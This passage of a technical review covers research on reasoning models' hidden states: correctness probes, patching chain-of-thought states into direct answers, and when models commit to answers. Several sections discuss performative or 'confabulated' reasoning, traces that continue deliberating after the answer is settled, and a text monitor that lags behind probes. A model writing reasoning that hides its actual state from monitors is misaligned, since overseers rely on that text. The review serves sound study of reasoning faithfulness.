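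The early signal could also come from an answer the trace has already reached. This model's traces had about six or seven chunks per MATH problem. If one chunk ends with 33 and the next begins with "Let me verify", the hidden states at the start of the second chunk can contain information about the 33. A probe that detected that 33 was right would then seem to predict the result of the check. A better test would use only the first chunk of each trace, or chunks whose answer differs from the previous one.

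### The comparison with an ordinary model

To find out whether the signal comes from reasoning training, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size and family. This probe did much worse on MATH than the probe for the distilled reasoning model. They suggest that training on long traces may strengthen a model's ability to verify its own answers.

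The comparison is uneven because the two probes were trained on different data. The ordinary model writes one short solution per problem, so its probe is given only final answers, while the reasoning model's probe was trained on intermediate ones. Zhang and colleagues partly account for this by also testing the reasoning model's probe on final answers. But that probe was trained on 6,259 labelled chunks, while the ordinary model's probe had at most 1,000 examples because the number of problems was capped at 1,000.

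The two models also wrote different text. By the end of a long trace, the reasoning model may have checked its answer several times, and a confirmed answer is more likely to be right. Its hidden states could reflect the results of those checks even if the model is no better at judging an answer without them. Running the same traces through both models, and training probes on equal numbers of examples, would separate the effect of the models' training from the effect of the text.

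### Whether the correctness signal goes unused

Stopping at answers the probe rated highly cut token use by up to 24% with almost no loss of accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the models don't make full use of the signal. The result shows that much of the later checking was unnecessary, but the signal could still influence, for example, how thoroughly the model checks or which of two conflicting answers it finally gives.

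Continuing to reason also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has ignored the signal. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, another check could still catch an error in the other 10% of cases. The reward used to train R1-Zero included no bonus for stopping early, and the five distilled models may have learned from R1 to check their answers whether or not a check was useful.

Zhang and colleagues only read the hidden states, so their experiments can't show whether the model uses the signal. Testing that would require changing the states. Researchers could steer the states after a correct answer towards the average for incorrect answers, and see whether the model checks for longer or abandons the answer. If the model's behaviour didn't change, that would be some evidence that it doesn't use this direction.

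### Copying a state into a direct answer

Patching is a stronger test, because the model itself has to use the copied state. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) applies it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K problems. Both are instruction-tuned models that reason because they are prompted to, and they have no separate thinking phase or end-of-thinking token.

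The model attempts each problem twice. One prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the experimenters save the hidden states at every token of the text it produces, the chain. The other prompt asks for the final number only. The experimenters then take a saved state from the chain and copy it into the last position of the direct prompt, at the same layer:

h_direct(last position, layer l) ← h_chain(position i, layer l)

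The model continues from there, and the patch counts as a success if the last number the model writes is the correct answer. Without a patch, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning, while Qwen solved 19.8% and 89.2%, respectively.

At least one patch succeeded on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Llama's chain had ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems. On 205 of these, at least one state from that chain led to the right answer.

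These percentages are high partly because there were many attempts. A Llama chain averages about 170 tokens, and patching each token at half of the 32 layers gives roughly 2,700 attempts per problem. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2% would solve 99.5% of the problems at least once. The share of patches that succeeded in each chain is more informative. In Llama's wrong chains, it averaged 12.6%, with a median of 8.1%.

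In one problem, someone feeds three cats 60 grams each twice a day, and the task is to find how long 720 grams of food will last. In its chain, Llama didn't multiply by the number of cats and answered 6 days. When Mehrafarin and colleagues copied the state at the word "need", the 13th token of that chain, into the direct prompt, the model wrote that it needed to find out how long the food would last for 3 cats. It then correctly calculated 720 / 360 = 2. The copied state came from very early in the chain, probably before the mistake, and seems to have made the model start reasoning again, this time with a better result.

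Several overall results suggest that this is common. In Llama, patches that led to a full written solution succeeded 62.5% of the time. When the patched model gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly better than the 8.7% without a patch. More than four fifths of the successful patches produced at least some written working before the answer, by a rough calculation from the published rates.

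States from the first quarter of the chain also worked more often (33.6%) than states from the last quarter (22.0%), and states at verbs worked more often (41.8%) than states at the results of calculations (19.2%). If the states stored a solution as the model worked it out, we would expect late states and results to do better. When the model had enough room to write, patching in the state from the best single location in the first quarter let it solve 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. We would expect this if the patch mainly overrode the instruction not to show steps.

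To check whether the content of the copied state matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer. The copied states therefore do more than disrupt the direct run, but their content could simply prompt the model to start setting out the problem. Sampling many reasoning chains for each problem from the original prompt would provide a useful comparison. If the model reached the right answer about as often as with patching, the states from the wrong chain would have added little.

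### Choosing patches by the known answer

The method's results look different on multiple-choice questions, where the model can be right by luck. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, film recommendations and yes-or-no questions. They call a state "recovering" if patching it into the direct prompt gives the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise.

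On average over the tasks, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering, counting both chains that ended correctly and chains that didn't. Without a patch, the direct prompt gave the right answer 46% of the time for Llama and 52% for Qwen, so patching made the answers considerably worse on average. Qwen's share of recovering states was highest, at close to one half, on tasks with two possible answers.

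Suppose a model has no information about which of four options is right, and each patch makes it name one at random. After ten patches, the chance that at least one has produced the correct option is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. An experimenter using the answer key would find recovering states for almost every question, and would find just as many using a wrong key. The experimenter uses knowledge of the correct answer to pick out the successful patches, and the model might not have that knowledge.

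Mehrafarin and Konstas make further use of the answer key. For each question, they average its recovering states into c⁺ and its failed states into c⁻, and combine them:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then rotate the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length. The model continues normally after this single change. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the 25 tasks.

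| Prompt or intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the question's recovering average, c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotated towards d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated towards the question's failed average, c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards an average of d over the whole task | 46% | 50% |

The models did better with the directions than with step-by-step reasoning, using about a tenth of the text. With the directions, Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong under both prompts, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of those it had got wrong. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions, the model's representation space holds a direction that leads to the correct answer.

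Such a direction exists, but it isn't clear that the model knows where it is. On a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, the recovering states are the ones that made the model say B, so their average may simply push the model towards saying B. The failed states support this reading. On five of the six tasks with two possible answers, rotating Llama's state towards c⁻ reduced its accuracy to between 5% and 11%, when guessing would give about 50%. Some of these responses may have contained no readable answer. If that doesn't explain the low accuracy, the same chain also supplied a direction that reliably produced the wrong answer, which doesn't show that the model knew the wrong answer to be true.

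Researchers could test this directly by picking a wrong answer for each question in advance and building a direction from the states that produce it. If that direction worked about as well as d, the 85% would measure how easily the model can be pushed towards a chosen answer.

The gain mostly disappears when the direction doesn't encode the answer to the specific question. A direction averaged over a whole task can't encode that, and using it did not change accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but this did not improve accuracy either.

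Arithmetic was the exception. The task-wide direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K, and from almost zero to 48% on a set of multi-step calculations. Qwen improved similarly. The model is unlikely to guess these numerical answers, and the direction is the same for every problem, so it probably works by getting the model to write out the calculation. The direct prompt suppresses this ability, but the improvement doesn't show that the hidden states already contained the solution.

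Linear probes could distinguish recovering states from failed ones on questions the probes had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The result didn't depend only on how far along the chain a state was. But the probes do not necessarily detect knowledge of the answer. A patch also counts as failed if the model's output contains no answer, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising states that lead the model to give any answer, right or wrong.

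Mehrafarin and Konstas note that models trained to reason at length may encode these states differently. Such models also restart and recheck within a single trace, so they may already make a second attempt without the patch that was needed here.

### Unwritten steps that the model uses

Information that never appears in the text can still affect the answer. Researchers at Anthropic give several examples in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer l, they measure how small changes in a hidden state affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and average over 1,000 texts:

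J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J_l and then applying the model's usual output matrix gives a ranked list of words.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is prominent in the lens at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

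A model can also carry out steps silently while writing about something else. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens during the copying. These examples are mostly short tasks, and the silent steps take place within the network's layers instead of over a long trace. They show that a model can carry out a few steps without writing them down, but they don't show how much of this happens during thousands of tokens of thinking.

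Some tasks depended on the unwritten content. The researchers removed the most active word patterns at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model remained fluent and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

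Whether the model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. The Anthropic researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. When the researchers swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence, so it evidently relied on some other representation of the language for those two tasks.

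The correctness signal that Zhang and colleagues found could be similar. A model might use it to choose between 41 and 33 when it writes the final answer, but not to decide when to stop checking. An intervention study that measured only trace length would not detect this use.

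## When the answer becomes fixed

Estimates of when a model settles on its answer range from before the first thinking token to near the end of the trace. Some of this range reflects real differences between models and tasks. The rest comes from how "settles" is defined, because different definitions can pick out different points in the same trace.

### One trace, several commitment points

In an invented example, a model reasons through a question with options A to D in ten steps. After each step, an experimenter forces an answer and reads the probability of each option. The trace first states at step 9 that the answer is A.

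| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Leading option | A | A | B | A | B | A | A | A | A | A |

A is the most probable answer at step 1, so by the loosest rule the model already has its answer there. If A needs more than half of the probability, the answer arrives at step 2. Neither rule accounts for the later steps at which B takes the lead. If A also has to stay ahead for the rest of the trace, the commitment point is step 6, and someone who reads only the text would put it at step 9. Depending on the rule, a researcher could correctly report that the model had its answer 10% of the way through the trace or that it was undecided for half of it.

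The stable definition, which gives step 6, is closest to what most people mean by "fixed". But we can only apply it in hindsight. At step 4, A leads with 0.62, and nothing in the readings so far shows that B is about to overtake it.

The point at which an answer appears fixed also depends on the method used to measure it, because forced answering stops the model's thinking while rollouts let it continue. Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right when it writes out the working. All rollouts from the empty trace reach the correct product, so measured by rollouts, the answer is fixed before the thinking starts. But a forced answer would be wrong until the last few lines. A probe trained to predict the final answer could differ from both, since it may detect signs of where the trace is heading that don't yet affect a forced answer.

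### A formal definition for yes-or-no questions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give an exact version of the stable definition. (They are a different group from the one that probed intermediate answers for correctness.) At each token position they calculate S, the log-probability that the model would continue with a given wording of an answer, and take the difference:

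δ = S(yes) − S(no)

The probability of "yes" relative to "no" is sigmoid(δ), so δ = 2 means about 88% for "yes". The commitment time is the first position where δ is at least 2 (or at most −2 if the eventual answer is "no") and after which the eventual answer stays more probable than the other until the text states it. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the stated answer.

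They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answered short arithmetic questions in a fixed format with the verdict on the last line. On questions about whether four numbers have an even sum, the verdict came after about 43 tokens on average, and the preference settled 17 tokens before it. On questions about whether one sum is larger than another, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the preference settled 31 tokens before it, so typically within about the first six tokens. The model was also less accurate on these comparisons, at 84% against 100% for the even-sum questions. In eight of the wrong responses, the preference settled on the wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before the model stated it. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

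A positive lead doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was missing from the earlier text, because the lead runs until an explicit verdict. A line that gives the total as 26, for example, would already settle whether the total is even. The lead also depends on the format. In a stricter replication, where software could read every verdict, leads were shorter but still positive. Zhang and colleagues also steered the hidden states, which shifted δ slightly but rarely changed which answer was ahead and did not reliably change the answer the model wrote.

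They also point out that letting a model continue from different points on a trace can show when it settled on its answer only if the continuations involve some randomness. If the model always picks its most probable token, restarting it from any point reproduces the rest of the trace exactly, so the final answer is the same regardless of when the model settled on it.

With more than two options, the definition must also specify what counts as stable. Stability could mean that the same answer stays the most probable, that it keeps a certain margin over the runner-up, or that the probability is concentrated on few answers. A distribution can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, if one option has a probability of 0.40 and three others have 0.20 each, the first is clearly the most probable, but the model is far from certain.

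### Commitment measured with rollouts

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, stop at every 16th token of a trace, sample 16 continuations and count the answers they reach. In their definition, a trace is committed from the first checkpoint k after which one answer always keeps at least 80% of the continuations:

k = min {k : for some answer a, pⱼ(a) ≥ 0.8 for every j ≥ k}

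They divide k by the length of the trace and leave the result undefined if no answer qualifies. They also count how often the leading answer switches and how often an earlier leader returns. If the probabilities in the invented trace were shares of rollouts, commitment would come at 0.6. There would be four switches, three of them returns, because only the first switch, to B at step 3, brings in a new leader.

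They applied this to 16 open models on four sets of maths and science questions. Commitment times for the same model on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.32 of the trace. Differences between models contributed 0.16 and differences between tasks 0.07. An average such as "this model commits halfway through" may therefore describe few of the model's traces.

Some of the spread within a model and task must come from differences in question difficulty, and some from noise. With 16 continuations, an answer must appear in at least 13 to stay above 80%. An answer with a true probability of 0.85 would fall short about a fifth of the time, and a single shortfall late in the trace moves the commitment point past it. Only one of the 16 models is a reasoning model, and the 600-token limit is far below the length of many reasoning traces.

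Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, delayed commitment. This follows from the method, because more random continuations are more likely to end in different answers. Under a rollout definition, the commitment point therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the answer a model would eventually give: an attention probe, forced answering, and a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads only what the model has written. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

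The main models were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. On MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

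Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference as a performativity rate, which compares how fast two accuracies rise:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 20% to 90%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, and the rate is their difference, 0.55. The published rates are averages of such differences over the trace, calculated after smoothing the curves.

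| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the two sets of questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS, so the claim that harder questions bring genuine reasoning fits R1 much better. This may be because the probes were trained on MMLU-Redux and transferred badly to GPQA-Diamond, where the GPT-OSS probe was right only 51% of the time, compared with 68% for R1's. However, forced answers need no training and show nearly the same pattern, so poor transfer is unlikely to be the full explanation.

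The rate compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rise, so it doesn't detect a constant gap between them. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text always lagged behind the hidden states. R1's rate of 0.012 therefore means that the two accuracies rose at nearly the same pace, but the hidden states could still contain information missing from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes and forced answers were still somewhat ahead of the monitor.

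The gap on easy questions also comes partly from how it is measured. The monitor has no text to read before the first sentence, so any question the model can answer from memory produces a gap at the start. A large rate shows that the text has not yet revealed the answer. Whether the text is also misleading depends on its content before the answer appears.

In one MMLU-Redux trace, R1's answer is arguably fixed before the reasoning starts. The question asks what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe gives R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% from the end of the prompt onward. R1 still writes that it needs to recall the term, and goes through all four options three times. Another trace looks like real deliberation. The question asks what a print statement outputs in Python 3, but the statement uses Python 2 syntax. The probe first predicts the answer that would be right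 in Python 2, with a probability that climbs to 90%. At step 38, R1 starts to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction change.

### Model size

The same comparison on MMLU-Redux with R1 and its distilled versions suggests that larger models settle on an answer earlier. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late. For the full R1, it was high from early in the trace. Averaged over the trace, probe accuracy was 55% for the smallest model, 64% to 73% for the middle three and 88% for the full R1.

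Size may matter mainly because it changes which questions are easy. The smallest model may have to work out a fact that the largest has memorised, so the trend could have the same cause as the difference between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. The small models are also distilled, so the models differ in more than size. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was too hard for the small models.

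### "Wait" moments and changes in the reading

If a model writes "wait" when its answer is already settled, the hesitation is presumably for show. To look for such cases, Boppana and colleagues separated the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. These made up 41% of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux. The monitor then marked every step in which the model backtracked, announced a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning.

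In the confident traces, 2.0% of steps were turning points of this kind, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the shares were 5.3% and 9.6%. These are only about twofold differences, although the abstract describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. The figures support the weaker claim that hesitation is more common when the model is uncertain, but a fair amount also occurs when the probe detects no uncertainty.

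It is also unclear whether written reconsiderations come before or after internal changes. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after the probe's top probability jumped by 20 percentage points as in stretches without such a jump. This would fit an internal change that comes first, but the pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the paper's main text describes turning points as coming before the jumps, while an appendix reports reconsiderations after 59% of jumps on MMLU-Redux, compared with 35% without a jump. The results also changed with the size of jump and the number of steps considered. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between reconsiderations and jumps.

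### The commitment boundary

A smooth average over many traces can hide sudden changes in each one. If ten traces each jump from 25% to 100% at a different point, their average climbs gradually. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at individual traces in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*.

They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the model's top choice for the next token. To make traces comparable, they rescaled it:

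p̃ᵢ = (pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀)

where p₀ is the confidence with no thinking and pₙ the confidence after the whole trace. If p₀ were 0.30 in the invented trace, the value at step 4 would be 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, and the value at step 6 would be 0.60/0.68, or 0.88.

For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, most values were close to 0 or 1. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Every trace has a largest rise, so the informative part is its size. In the median trace, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest, and afterwards confidence never fell below the halfway point between p₀ and pₙ.

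In maths, we would expect a sudden jump if the model works out its answer. A total such as 4,003 becomes likely when the last column is done, rather than steadily during the calculation. The boundary may often be the sentence in which the trace first reaches a full solution, in which case the answer is also visible in the text by then.

Before the boundary, many traces pass through wrong guesses that the model would give with some confidence (0.69 on average for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500). Traces with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to share wrong guesses. In the median pair, 71% of the guesses in either trace appeared in both. The wrong guesses seem to come from the problem more than from chance, and they are good evidence that the text before the boundary helps the model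 reach its answer.

The boundary's position varied mainly by model. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its thinking tokens, depending on the task, while GPT-OSS-20B took 43% to 68%. The tasks were MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic.

Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to recognise from the hidden states whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final answer. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, the probe detected the switch to a final answer in 98% of traces, but usually late. It identified the exact sentence in only 4% of traces, and the median delay was 19% of the trace.

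### Comparing each step with the text

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at every step whether the model's hidden states and its text matched on whether the answer had been reached. They studied nine open models on seven sets of problems. They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. On average, the two measures matched at 61.9% of steps.

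With the invented probabilities, this measure depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, hidden states and text agree only at steps 3, 9 and 10, or 30% of the time. At 0.8, they agree at steps 1 to 5, 9 and 10, or 70% of the time. In the real data, however, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the average by less than 0.003. The probabilities must rarely have fallen between those values, which fits the abrupt transitions that Scalena and colleagues found.

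The measure has other weaknesses. It tracks the correct answer rather than the model's final answer, so a model that settles firmly on a wrong option never counts as committed. A trace may also count as having reached the answer as soon as it lists the options. This could explain why, on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, the answer tended to appear in the text before it appeared in the hidden states. Agreement on MMLU-Pro was 0.895 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.193 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.897 for the 32-billion one. Such a large difference within one model family probably reflects the measurement more than it reflects when the models commit.

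Of the 168,302 mismatches that Li and colleagues recorded, 58.0% were steps they call confabulated, meaning that the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02. They interpret these steps as text written after the model has settled on an answer, but the criterion doesn't require this, so the 58.0% is not the share of reasoning that comes after the model has settled. They estimate that 85% of these steps came from traces in which the hidden states did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text.

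To test whether the answer signal affects the output, they removed it. If d is the direction in the output matrix that stands for the correct answer's token, scaled to length 1, the intervention is

h̃ = h − α(h · d)d

If the state is h = (2, −1) and the answer direction is d = (1, 0), a strength of α = 1 removes the answer component and gives (0, −1). A strength of α = 10 pushes the state far in the opposite direction, to (−18, −1). Li and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability.

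The biggest change came in the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 on ProsQA, a planning task that involves tracing paths between made-up words. Intervening late in the network changed whether the answer was right in 11 of 20 cases (55%). On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was at most 10% for every model. Some of the changed outputs had broken down, such as one that repeated "ump" over and over. Removing a random direction at the same strengths would show how much of the effect is general damage.

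The test supports the claim that the direction matters for writing the answer, which is expected because the direction was taken from the output matrix. The test doesn't show when the answer became fixed. Showing that would require intervening at different steps of the trace and finding the step from which the intervention no longer works.

### Where the disagreements come from

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the task. R1's results on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond were very different even though they were measured the same way, so neither the model nor the definition can explain the difference.

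Scalena and colleagues argue that the model family matters more than difficulty. But they excluded traces if the model could answer the question correctly without thinking, or if thinking raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. These are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers. The two findings are compatible if difficulty determines whether a model needs to think, and the model family determines how much it writes after it has finished working out the answer.

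The two groups also measure different things. If a model writes "so n = 12" 30% of the way through its trace and spends the rest checking, Scalena and colleagues would count the remaining 70% as coming after commitment. Boppana and colleagues would count none of that 70% as hidden, because the monitor can read the answer as easily as the probe can.

Expressing the boundary as a percentage adds to the confusion, because the percentage also depends on how long the model continues after finding its answer. If two models both find their answer after 1,300 tokens, but one stops at 2,000 tokens and the other at 10,000, their boundaries are at 65% and 13%. This could explain some of the difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS.

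Olmo-3's commitment in arithmetic is measured as late partly because Dalton counted only stable answers that were correct. The very early signals for tool calls and refusals are about a choice between two actions, which a model can often make from the request alone. Both results are weak evidence about when a reasoning model settles on an answer to a hard question with a single correct answer.

### Whether the remaining text does nothing

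Scalena and colleagues use the term "epiphenomenal" for the part of a trace that comes after the forced answer stops changing. They mean that this part has little or no effect on the answer, but they warn against treating it as useless.

The stable definition sets the commitment point as the point after which the answer doesn't change, so the absence of later changes is true by definition. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 traces, but they had selected those steps because the probability of the answer barely moved.

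A fairer test picks the point using only the trace so far, such as the first step at which confidence in some answer reaches 90%, and counts how many traces end with a different answer. The Python trace would count, since the probe had reached 90% before the reasoning about versions changed the answer. Looking only at traces in which the answer stayed the same makes all checking seem pointless.

Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the later text. Using AIME 2025 problems and GPT-OSS-20B, they changed a share of the numbers in the trace by up to 5 and made the model answer again. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before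 it.

The earlier text clearly matters more, but changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model probably doesn't ignore the later text. The comparison also gave the model a better chance of recovering from changes to the later numbers, because the whole original solution was still there. When the researchers altered the numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, which left the model no intact checks to recover from.

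Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the effect of stopping a trace at a confabulated step depends on the task. They forced an answer at that step and compared it with an answer forced one or two steps away. Stopping at the confabulated step gave 8 percentage points higher accuracy on a logical deduction task and made no difference on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On the logic problems of PrOntoQA, accuracy was 4.5 points lower, but this was not statistically significant. The gain on the deduction task may be partly due to selection, because they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had its highest probability.

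They also replaced the text of one step with text from another problem and kept the rest of the trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and replacing a random other step lowered it by 2.1. Confabulated steps seem to matter less, but most single steps hardly matter by this test, perhaps because a trace repeats its important results.

Extra checking can change an answer. When Li and colleagues added, after a complete response, a sentence telling the model to verify each step, Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 10% to 62.5% on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions. The original 10% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the first responses may have contained no readable answer, and the second pass may only have supplied one. On PrOntoQA, the same instruction reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 87.5% to 65%, so checking can also make a model abandon a correct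 answer.

The forced prompt could also distort the estimate of when the model commits to an answer. The model might seem to commit too early if it gives a plausible guess that it would have gone on to question. It might also seem to commit too late, because interrupting a model can make its answer worse.

Resampling would avoid this problem. Researchers could let the model continue naturally from the boundary 100 times and compare its final answers with the forced one. If 99 agree, the later text rarely changes the answer to that question. If ten differ and most of those are corrections, the checking is useful, even though any single trace would probably show no change.

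## What the probes are reading

Much of the evidence so far comes from probes. Right answers tend to come from easier questions and shorter traces, so a probe can predict correctness fairly well from difficulty or length, without detecting whether the argument is going well.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe adds to what the text already shows. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in thinking mode, on 35,854 hard maths problems. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be right. The probe is a small transformer that reads one position per step at two layers, so it can combine information from the whole trace.

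At the last step, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that only a gain of at least 0.05 over this classifier would count as evidence that a probe uses information from the hidden states, and the gain was about 0.036. That gain is too consistent to be noise, so the probe does detect something that the eleven features miss. But eleven features are a crude summary of thousands of tokens, and a classifier that used more information from the text might match the probe.

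Trace length, problem difficulty, the source of the problem and the form of the answer predict part of the probe's score. Removing that part lowered the AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72, so these variables account for more than a quarter of the probe's advantage over guessing.

### Three kinds of failure

A trace can end in a wrong answer because the problem is beyond the model, because one step ruined a promising attempt, or because the model was unlucky at the end. To tell these cases apart, Subhnil and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 rollouts from the start of each failed trace and from about every second step. If V_t is the share of rollouts from step t that reach the right answer, the best value still ahead is

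V*_t = max of V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

They call a trace recoverable at step t as long as V*_t is above 0.1. In this invented trace, the failing step is step 4:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 4/8 | 5/8 | 0/8 | 3/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Best value still ahead | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 doesn't count as the failing step, even though all its rollouts fail, because some succeed again from step 3. If every entry were zero, the trace would be a "capability gap", meaning the model could never solve the problem. If the last entry were 2/8, the trace would be a "near miss", meaning it was still recoverable when it ended. Of the larger model's failed traces, 53% were capability gaps, 38% became unrecoverable at one step and 9% were near misses.

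The "never solvable" group could include problems that the model can solve, but only with more than 4,096 tokens. That was the limit for each rollout, whereas the original traces had a budget of about 16,000.

The table shows how often the correctness probe missed each kind of failure, meaning it gave a failed trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Model | Never solvable | Lost at one step | Still recoverable |
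|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 71% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 81% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. More than 80% of all traces were correct, so the probe's scores tend to be high. It can therefore overrate most of the failures and still be well calibrated overall (its calibration error was 0.01 to 0.02).

The contrast between lost and recoverable traces is more interesting, but it shrinks after controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's chances at the start. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 22 points to 3.7 for the smaller one. Subhnil and colleagues had set 8 points as the smallest effect worth counting, so the smaller model's gap falls below their threshold.

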